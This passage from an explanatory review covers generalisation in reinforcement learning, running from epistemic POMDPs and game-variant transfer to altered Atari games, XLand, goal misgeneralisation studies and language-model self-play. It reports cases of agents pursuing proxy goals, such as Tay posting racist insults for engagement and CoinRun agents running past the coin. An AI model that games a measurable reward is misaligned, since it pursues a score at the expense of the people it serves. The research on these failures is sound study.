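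Search partly fixes the problem if the programmer gives it the new rules. It can follow every line from 6 counters to the end of the game and find the right move. From 30 counters, a search that looks only a few moves ahead has to rely on the values learned under the old rules, which favour taking two and leaving 28. The opponent can then take three and leave 25, which is a losing position for the player to move in the reversed game.

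### One decision process or many

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each starting state. It also specifies the probability of each next state and the reward for each action in each state, along with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Against a fixed opponent, Go is a single MDP, and a new position is another of its states.

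A contextual MDP describes many related tasks. Each state is a pair (c, s′). The context c stays fixed for a whole episode, while s′ changes as the agent acts. In the counter games, c could be whether taking the last counter wins or loses, and s′ the number of counters left. The agent trains on a sample of contexts, and its performance is its average return (the discounted sum of its rewards) over all contexts. A new task is a context outside the training sample.

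Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that new contexts cause trouble even when they come from the same distribution as the training contexts, so that the tasks have shifted in neither density nor support. The trouble begins because a limited set of training contexts, D, is usually compatible with several different MDPs. An ideal reasoner would give each candidate M a probability P(M | D). If the reasoner's initial beliefs were sound, the expected test return of a policy π would be

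Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in M. The agent has to act well on average over all the candidates, without being told which one is real.

This is the same problem as acting in a partially observed MDP (POMDP), where the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is which MDP the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues call it an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge, even when the environment itself is fully observable.

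### A maze with the exit on the right

Suppose an agent trains in mazes whose exit is always at the right-hand edge, and receives a reward of 1 when it gets there. Two accounts of the task fit everything it experiences. The reward may be for reaching the exit, or it may be for reaching the right-hand edge. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if the exit matters / probability of the data if the edge matters).

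In the training mazes, both accounts predict the same reward for every sequence of moves, so the fraction is always 1. If the odds were even before training, they are still even after a million episodes. The agent may have become much better at avoiding dead ends, but it has gained no evidence about the goal. One maze with the exit on the left would show which account is right as soon as the agent reached the exit and received the reward.

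A real network learns some policy that earns the reward in training, without calculating these odds. Its inductive bias determines which policy it learns, just as it determines how a network continues a curve beyond its data. Moving right wherever possible may well be easier to learn than recognising an exit.

Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a straight corridor, with the exit ten steps to the left and a bare wall ten steps to the right. If it is unsure whether the reward is for reaching the exit or the edge, a sensible policy is to try one end and turn back if no reward comes. If it tried the right-hand end first, it would collect the reward after 10 steps if the edge was rewarded and after 30 if the exit was. If it always went right, it would collect nothing when the exit was rewarded. Ordinary training does not teach the agent to turn back, because in every training maze it had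 already received the reward by that point.

Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a guessing game based on photographs of clothing. The agent sees one image and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. They trained it with a deep Q-network, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and picks the best. When the trained agent's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode. Two altered versions performed equally well in training but did better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order from most to least likely.

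Suppose an image is a shirt with probability 90% and a coat with probability 10%. An agent that tries "shirt" and then "coat" makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory cannot take account of its failed guesses, so it has to randomise, because if it always answered "shirt" it would never finish when the image is a coat. Ghosh and colleagues derive that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's probability, which here means 75% for "shirt" and 25% for "coat". It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average.

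They also prove that a policy that is optimal in one of the candidate MDPs can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy under uncertainty. They illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map to identify the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works in 95% of zoos. It has learned to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so it relies on maps. In new zoos it will misread some, and if it misreads more than 5%, looking through the windows would be better. Training gives it no reason to do so, because maps are the better choice in every training zoo.

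For a more realistic test, Ghosh and colleagues used Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. They trained an agent on 50 levels of a maze game with the widely used method PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The agent's return on new levels fell as training continued and ended below that of the random policy it started from. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing. The combined policy can still take any action that at least one of the four favours. LEEP avoided the decline and, with 200 training levels, outperformed PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth.

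These experiments cover only mild novelty, since the new levels belonged to the same game and had the same purpose. The maze argument applies more widely because it doesn't depend on the training method. LEEP can make an agent hedge between the possibilities, but it cannot identify the goal from mazes that contain no information about it.

### If tasks can be generated

Ghosh and colleagues accept that the robot would learn to read new maps if it trained in enough zoos. A defender of game-trained agents can build on this, because a program can generate zoos. A contextual MDP is formally one large MDP whose state includes the context, so a new task is a new state. Go networks cope with unfamiliar positions after training on millions of others, and an agent trained on millions of tasks might cope with unfamiliar tasks for the same reason. A changing goal would then no longer be an obstacle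 to learning, because it would be one more input that varies during training. Li and Webb's transformers make this more plausible, because they learned abstract patterns once their data were varied enough.

An extension of the counter games shows how an agent might handle a new task. If players may take up to m counters per turn and taking the last counter wins, the lost positions are the multiples of m + 1. If taking the last counter loses, the lost positions are 1 and every number one greater than those multiples. Suppose an agent trains on both goals with m equal to 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the input states the goal and the value of m. If it learns the general formula, it can play the new task of m = 4 correctly without retraining.

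An agent that learned a separate rule for each value of m would do as well in training as one that learned the formula, but it would fail at m = 4. Adding more games increases the memory needed to store separate rules, which favours the formula but does not guarantee that the agent will learn it. With m = 50, the agent would also have to extrapolate far beyond the values it trained on. With several heaps, it would need something like the nim-sum, and single-heap games provide no evidence of that.

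Training on varied tasks therefore answers the objection that a trained network can only ever know one task. A narrower problem remains, because the designer of the task generator decides which tasks can appear at all. DeepMind built XLand, a generator of simple three-dimensional games, on the idea of training with varied tasks, and its results are a better guide than the argument alone.

### Tasks and rewards from the world

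A more ambitious proposal is to let the world supply the tasks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that game-trained agents did not progress from simulations, which are closed problems with one exact reward, to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models gained a much wider range of abilities by imitating human text, but Silver and Sutton think imitation alone is unlikely to take a system beyond what people already know.

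Their agents would combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Each agent would have one continuous stream of experience over months or years, rather than short, separate conversations, and would keep learning throughout. It would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as text. It would plan with a world model, a learned predictor of the results of its actions, and correct the model whenever its predictions were wrong.

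In Silver and Sutton's proposal, an agent's rewards would come from measured results. They contrast an expert who judges a cake by its recipe with a person who has eaten the cake. The expert may reject a good recipe because it looks odd, and an agent trained on such judgements would never learn that the recipe works. A reward based on the taste of the finished cake avoids this problem, although it still comes from a person.

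An agent that learns continuously doesn't have to succeed at a new task at once, because it can practise, as AlphaZero practises a new game. But it needs a score for the task. Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that observes the user and the environment and returns a reward. This network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust the reward network, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

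Their main example of success is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows that learning from experience can go well beyond the human examples it starts from, even outside games. But formal mathematics has exact rules and a checker that is almost never wrong, so it is much more like Go than like fitness coaching.

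Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Its new staff include Wojciech Czarnecki, lead author on the spinning-top account of games, who also worked on AlphaStar.

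The company's plan goes further than the 2025 paper. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes an agent with no pretraining and no human data that learns "in a world built to teach it". AlphaProof used human data, so it is not a precedent for this. Huang and Lin point instead to AlphaGo Zero, which had a perfect simulator, an exact score, a matched opponent and a single goal. They do not explain who will build the teaching world or what it will contain. Lightspeed, another investor, mentions only "engineering environments" on its page *Ineffable Intelligence*. The company had no product in June 2026, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). It does not appear to have published any research results by early October, so for now the plan has to be judged on its reasoning.

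### Who supplies the simulator, the scores and the tasks?

Self-play has coped with hidden information and long games where a perfect simulator and a clear winner were available. In 2018, Quanta Magazine named StarCraft II as a game still beyond AI, because players see only part of the map and a game can involve thousands of moves. AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players the following year. Doubts about self-play have held up better for tasks that lack a perfect simulator and a clear winner.

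Finn gave the example of a robot arm learning to screw on a bottle cap. A simulation can teach the arm basic physics, but it does not reproduce the details of how surfaces touch, so the arm has to practise with real bottles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that a perfect model of an environment is very different from a learned estimate, especially when reality is complex.

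MuZero, a later DeepMind program, is a partial answer. It played Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level while planning with a model it had learned. But it learned the model from unlimited practice in the real games, which always returned the true result of each move. A world model trained on less experience has a training distribution of its own and may be wrong outside it.

Planning can make such errors worse, because it selects the actions that the model overrates. Suppose a hundred actions are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Silver and Sutton answer that the agent will try the action, see the result and correct the model. That works well where mistakes do little harm and results come quickly.

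Agents often get much less practice at real-world tasks than at games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, but an agent that advises one person about sleep gets one result a night and would need over 13,000 years to collect as many. With a million users it would need only five nights, so the problem is less serious for popular services than for rare or slow tasks. Silver and Sutton mention that drug trials can't be completed overnight, and list this as a possible safety benefit because it would slow any self-improvement. It also limits how much practice their agents can have.

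Scores raise a different problem, because what is easy to measure may not be what anyone wants. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. In his account, it learned to post racist insults because they engaged people most, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results might similarly drill its pupil on past papers. Silver and Sutton reply that users can report dissatisfaction and the reward network will adapt, but they concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment with what people want.

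This seems a reasonable answer when the user can see the fault. It is weaker for a new task, because the reward network is itself making predictions about a goal that was not in its training data. If exam results and fluency always rose together in that data, the network has the same problem as the agent in the maze, and more data of the same kind will not show which of the two the user values.

In self-play, the opponent supplies tasks of suitable difficulty. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that when one side discovers something, the other immediately uses it against them, so the difficulty rises with the learner's skill. A robot learning to open bottles has no such opponent, so its tasks may be too hard for it ever to earn a reward or too easy for it to learn anything more. Even in a two-player game, Straka and colleagues had to make the early Generals.io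 maps easier by hand.

A second learner could take over this job by proposing tasks and earning a reward for those that the first learner can solve only some of the time. This would restore much of what a matched opponent provides. But the second learner could propose only tasks that the environment can represent and the scoring rule can mark, and people would still have to supply the environment and the rule.

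## Do agents trained in games cope with changed rules and new environments?

Researchers have tested game-trained agents on changes ranging from a larger board to tasks with new goals. How well the agents cope depends on what changes and how much that feature varied during training.

### Larger boards and different rules

An AlphaZero network cannot play on a board of another size, because its last layers have one output for each move on the original board. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, avoided this problem with purely convolutional networks, which can work on a board of any size. They used AlphaZero-style self-play to train a separate network for each of many games and variants, for 20 hours each. They then tested each network on variants it had not trained on, with the network trained on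 that variant as its opponent.

The table gives results for Hex, in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. Each figure is the newcomer's win rate over 300 games against the network trained on that board. Both players used tree search with 800 simulations per move.

| Newcomer trained on | Played on 7 × 7 | Played on 11 × 11 | Played on 13 × 13 | Played on 19 × 19 |
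|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | – | 15% | 77% | 92% |
| 11 × 11 | 20% | – | 100% | 100% |
| 13 × 13 | 5% | 0% | – | 100% |
| 19 × 19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

The Hex network trained on 11 × 11 boards won every game against the 19 × 19 network on 19 × 19 boards. This is a support shift, because boards of that size never occur in 11 × 11 training. However, the 19 × 19 network was probably weak. Games on large boards take longer, so it completed fewer rounds of training in its 20 hours, and it also lost every game on the smaller boards. Practice on a small board seems to be an efficient way to learn Hex, and much of what the network learns there carries over, but the result does not show how it would do against a network trained thoroughly on the large board. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, a network trained on 15 × 15 boards won 66% of its games on 19 × 19, but one trained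 on 9 × 9 won only 19%.

A change of goal was much more damaging. In misère Hex, the player who completes a connection loses. A network trained on ordinary 11 × 11 Hex played one trained on misère Hex, and each lost every game played under the other's rules. The board and the legal moves are the same in both games, and noise in self-play can lead to any legal position, so the inputs undergo only a density shift. But the correct moves change, so there is also a concept shift. The search followed the right rules in each match, but it still relied on the network's values for unfinished games, much as in the reversed counter game.

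Transfer between different games mostly failed too, with win rates close to zero. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a 5 × 5 form of shogi, which won 97% of its games at full shogi. The full game has a larger board and four more piece types, so this is another support shift. Soemers and colleagues helped the network by matching the pieces of the two games, by name where possible and otherwise by the similarity of their rules. Its opponent, the network trained on full shogi, may again have been weak.

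Soemers and colleagues then gave the transferred networks another 20 hours of training on the new game. In Breakthrough, a race to get a piece across the board, the network trained on a 6 × 6 board had won only 7% of its games on a 10 × 10 board. After the extra training, it won 99% against the network that had trained for 20 hours only on the larger board. But earlier training sometimes did lasting harm. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often lost most of their games at ordinary Hex even after the extra 20 hours. One possible reason is that draws are common in some variants of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, so what the networks had learned about likely results was misleading.

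Researchers more often train a new agent for each game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch on variants of chess, such as chess without castling. This is a useful way to find out how a new rule affects play, but the agent carries over nothing learned under other rules.

### Simplified video games

Much research on reinforcement learning uses video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick movements and receives the change in score as its reward. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered versions of these games. Most of the alterations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so added difficulty cannot easily explain a lower score.

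The alterations overwrite values in the game's memory while it runs. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, one alteration keeps the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that Pong agents rely on this cue, although images of what the network attends to suggest that it also tracks the ball.

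The table compares two kinds of agent with people who had just learned the game. One kind uses PPO, the method from Ghosh and colleagues' maze-game experiment, and the other uses IMPALA, which was designed for training on many machines at once. Each cell gives the typical score before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still as the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
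| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop moving | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

These are support shifts, since the original games never include a red ball in Breakout or ten lanes of stationary traffic in Freeway. Blüml and colleagues subtract a random player's score before measuring each drop. A random player scores about −21 in Pong, so PPO fell from 39 points above random to 6, a drop of about 85%. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games used to compare agents with people, and the other methods generally lost more. The 128 human players improved in 13 of the 15.

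An agent's score can drop sharply when a game is altered and still be higher than the human players' score. IMPALA scored 76 in the altered Breakout, where the human players scored 10, and its average over all the alterations stayed above the level of expert players. The human players were beginners with a lot of room to improve, whereas many of the agents started with very high scores. Even so, PPO outscored the human players in the original Pong, Freeway, Breakout and Kangaroo but fell behind them in the altered versions, although the humans had played for less than an hour.

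The comparison with humans is also uneven. Participants read a description of the game and its aim before they started, and the sample page for Freeway stated that all the cars would be stopped. After 25 to 30 minutes with the original game, they had 15 minutes with the altered one, during which they could keep learning. The agents had no description, and their networks did not change during the test. The study is good evidence that a trained network can fail after a trivial change to its input, but weaker evidence that people and agents would differ so much if both could practise the altered game.

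Some of the failures came from the way the agents perceived the screen. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the positions or outlines of objects instead of raw pixels. When the player's boxer turned red in Boxing, the ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1, but two agents that received object outlines scored 80 and 96. Object-based input helped little when the way a game works changed, and none of the agents that used it scored in Kangaroo without enemies.

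Kangaroo also shows that an agent's ability to cope with changes to a game depends heavily on the goal it learned to pursue. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents concentrate on the monkeys. The rescue is easy once the monkeys are removed, but the agents had apparently never learned to attempt it.

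### New levels of the same game

An Atari agent plays much the same levels millions of times, so training does little to encourage behaviour that would still work if the game changed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the 16 Procgen games to examine this problem. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many an agent trains on and then test it on others.

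Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels increased, but in some games it took about 10,000 levels to close. In many games, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on the training levels, although they saw each one less often.

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same generator, so they have the same distribution. The agents failed on the test levels because they had trained on only a few hundred levels, too small a sample of what the generator can produce. Training on more levels solves that problem, but the agents still get practice only with the features the generator varies.

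### Training across many tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's generator of three-dimensional games, which varies the goal as well as the surroundings. Each task combines a landscape, movable objects, one or more players, and a goal for each player. Goals are built from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a yellow cube or seeing an opponent. The agent receives its goal as an input and is rewarded while the goal is met. The goal is therefore one more input that varies in training, as suggested earlier.

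DeepMind's agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks across 700,000 games and 4,000 landscapes. DeepMind then tested them on generated tasks that were not used in training and on hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag. The agents earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. When an agent had not learned how to reach its goal, it often moved objects around until it happened to meet the goal, and then stopped.

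Earning some reward is a low standard, and moving objects at random will sometimes meet it. It is still much better than how the agents in Kangaroo behaved, and with a short period of further training, the agents learned some difficult tasks that a new network could not learn in the same time. DeepMind had excluded the test tasks from training, so they had zero probability in the training distribution, which formally makes this a support shift. But each test task was a new combination of relations and objects that the agents had met many times. The hand-designed games used the same building blocks, so none of the tests required a new kind of action or goal.

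The successor, AdA (short for adaptive agent), had to discover some of the rules for itself. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind added rules under which, for example, two objects that touch turn into a third, and often hid these rules from the agent. AdA had several attempts at each task, but its network's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it had to learn from its memory of earlier attempts.

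DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks held out from training, and compared it with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA typically improved over its first few attempts about as quickly as people did, although it could not solve some of the hand-designed tasks. Its training tasks left it uncertain at the start and gave it several attempts, so they rewarded trying one possibility and turning to another if it failed, which was the behaviour missing from the corridor example.

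AdA's test tasks also came from the same space as its training tasks, so they were again new only in how they combined familiar elements. The results of both projects suggest that varied training produces agents that can handle new tasks of the kinds their task generator can produce. They do not show whether such an agent would do any better than an untrained one in a game with different controls, different physics or a goal that XLand's relations cannot describe.

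Tests outside the training environment are rarer. One early example is *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), in which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated humanoids to wrestle by self-play. A trained wrestler stayed on its feet when the researchers removed the opponent and applied a strong wind-like force that was absent from its training. A humanoid trained only to walk fell over. This support shift is mild because opponents had pushed the wrestler from all directions throughout its training. Self-play helped by supplying a wide range of disturbances that nobody had to design.

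Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, a single policy controlled all the cars and learned from about 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. The researchers varied the rewards from car to car, so some drove more aggressively or more carefully than others. The trained policy outperformed the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks that other groups had built, some of which use traffic recorded on real roads.

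This is stronger evidence than a test on held-out tasks from the same generator, because the roads and traffic came from elsewhere. It is hard to say whether the shift was in density or support, since the policy had trained with so many driving styles that it had probably met situations like those in the recordings, only in different proportions. In the terms used earlier, GIGAFLOW coped with new positions and new opponents. It did not face a new task, since it still had to reach a destination without hitting anything, and the tests, like the training, took place in simulation.

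### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

An agent can act competently in a new environment and still do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from failures of capability. An agent that falls into a pit because the pit looks unfamiliar has lost a skill, whereas an agent that misgeneralises its goal keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

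The best-known example is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is the same failure as in the maze example, but with a real network. The change is a support shift because the training levels never had a coin anywhere but the far right.

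More varied training can reduce the problem if it separates the goal from its substitute. For CoinRun, this means putting the coin elsewhere in some training levels. This replaces the support shift with a density shift, as with the small models that learned a missing combination from a few examples. But the designer has to know which two things the agent might confuse, and a more complicated environment may have many candidates.

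An agent's own success can also cause the shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a small grid world in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. One agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were usually present, so it could do well either by always preferring shields or by preferring them only when there were monsters. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed every monster early on, after which only apples were worth collecting. The agent trained on short episodes had rarely been in that situation, so this is mainly a density shift. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had been in it often enough, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

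These examples show that an agent may learn the wrong goal, but they don't help much to predict which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied that question by training many very simple agents, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal. Another 96 trained on one goal and then on a second, for 3 million steps each.

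Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes in each of 276 test environments, one for every pair from a set of 24 objects. These environments are a support shift because these agents had never seen two objects in one maze. Some of the test objects also had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

Nothing in the agents' training determined how they should choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one over the other. An agent that chooses A over B with odds of three to one, and B over C with the same odds, should choose A over C with odds of nine to one. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs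 and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object about 90% of the time.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences, but these did not always match the training goal. After training on a red cross, an agent preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes. After training on a red diamond, it preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Despite these preferences, most agents ignored most objects.

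Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

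Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model that assigns a value to each colour and each shape. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its features, and the modelled agent reaches a lone object with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training on an object changes the values of its features until v reaches a fixed target. In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can also change the value of another. The following figures come from a simplified version in which all features gain equally and independently, so the colour and the shape each receive half of the increase v needs to reach the target. All values start at 0, and the target is 4.

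| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the new goal shares nothing with the old one, so training on it leaves the values of blue and diamond unchanged. In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 2 at the start of the second stage because it is red. It needs only 2 more, so red rises to 3 and cross to 1. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, this agent would choose the diamond about 73% of the time, even though its latest training was on crosses. If the two goals were trained in the opposite order, it would prefer the cross.

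The full model has 57 adjustable constants, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in some of their mazes. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two goals better than any alternative they tried. A version that considered only the last stage of training did much worse. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model when both were fitted to all the agents, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

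The study used one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and it trained each agent only once. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of convolutional networks and may not appear in other kinds of network. Brown and Young studied training in stages because developers also train language models in stages, with different objectives, but they have not yet tested whether early goals persist in the same way in language models.

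## Does self-play by language models improve reasoning outside the games?

AlphaZero's networks were trained only on their games, so practising chess could only improve their chess. A language model that practises poker has also been trained on a great deal of mathematics, science and code, and the practice might improve how it uses that material. Since 2025, researchers have reported gains of this kind in small models. The gains seem real, but the evidence that they come from strategy learned in the games is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

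### Two methods with one name

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play two-player zero-sum games in text. A program picks a game, describes the position and tells the model which player it is. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. The program applies the move and describes the new position to the same model, which now plays the other side. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes the winner's reasoning and moves more probable and the loser's less probable. SPIRAL has no tree search, which AlphaGo Zero uses to find better moves for its network to imitate, so the model learns only from the result.

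In the second method, used by Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model sets itself problems and solves them. In Absolute Zero, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer might write a short program that reverses a list and drops the first item, with the input 3, 1, 4. An interpreter, software that runs programs, returns the correct output of 1, 3. The solver then tries several times to predict the output without running the program, and earns a reward for each correct prediction. The proposer earns a reward if the solver succeeds only some of the time. Training updates the model in both roles, and the cycle repeats. Absolute Zero reported gains on mathematics tests as well as programming tests. R-Zero poses mathematics questions and has no interpreter, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

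Some researchers deny that this second method is self-play in the game-theoretic sense, because the proposer and the solver are not opponents. If the solver's success rate on some kind of problem rises from 0 to 50%, both earn more, so the game is not zero-sum and the guarantee that a zero-sum equilibrium gives against unfamiliar opponents does not apply. Liu and colleagues object more mildly that single-turn problems lack the multi-turn competition of a game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, stress that the proposer cannot manipulate the reward when the outcome of a game decides it. The distinction matters less for transfer, because the equilibrium guarantee concerns results within the game and gives no reason to expect better mathematics.

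### Three small games

Liu and colleagues used three games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player holds one card from a three-card deck and can bet or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade five resources that they value differently. Training lasted 400 steps. The table gives average scores on eight tests: six in mathematics, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects). For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

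| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The smallest model gained 10.5 points, and three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result, so luck does not explain the gain. The last two models in the table had already been trained further after pretraining, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. That pattern would make sense if self-play mostly gave models something they also get from ordinary further training.

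The choice of opponent made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B-Base practised Kuhn poker against itself, its average reasoning score rose to 43.4. When it practised against a fixed opponent, the score fell from its starting level to 33.4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 with Mistral Small 3. Yet the model trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5% of them, so a model can evidently become good at a game without reasoning any better elsewhere.

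Liu and colleagues attribute self-play's advantage to an opponent that improves along with the learner. As evidence, they report that the self-play model won 50% to 52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. This evidence seems weak, because two identical players would also each win about half their games. The comparison with fixed opponents is much better evidence that self-play helped.

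Self-play also helped with larger versions of the same games, such as Tic-Tac-Toe on a 5 × 5 board. Moving to these versions is a support shift relative to the self-play games, though pretraining text may well have covered them. The self-play model's average win rate fell from 47.1% on the original games to 36.1% on the larger ones, while that of the model trained to imitate Qwen3-32B fell from 39.1% to 18.4%.

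### Thinking collapse

The rules of poker don't reward a player for explaining a bet. In a comparison run without one component of their method, Liu and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it answered with only a move. This "thinking collapse", as they call it, set in between 100 and 200 steps, and accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

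Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The version that collapsed lacked a baseline, an estimate of the expected result that their full method subtracts from each result. Suppose the first player in a game wins 70% of the time and there are no draws. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, that player's average result is 0.4. Without a baseline, training would on average reinforce whatever the model writes as first player and discourage whatever it writes as second player, however good the moves are. With a baseline of 0.4 for the first player, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the average result is zero. A response then gains probability only if it does better than responses from that seat usually do. Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average for each game and seat, and with this baseline the reasoning stayed at a stable length.

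The baseline keeps the reasoning from disappearing but does not favour reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. "A king beats a queen" can win a hand of poker just as well as a calculation of expected values can. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 read the games and score the reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games but replaced the adjusted result A with

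A · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

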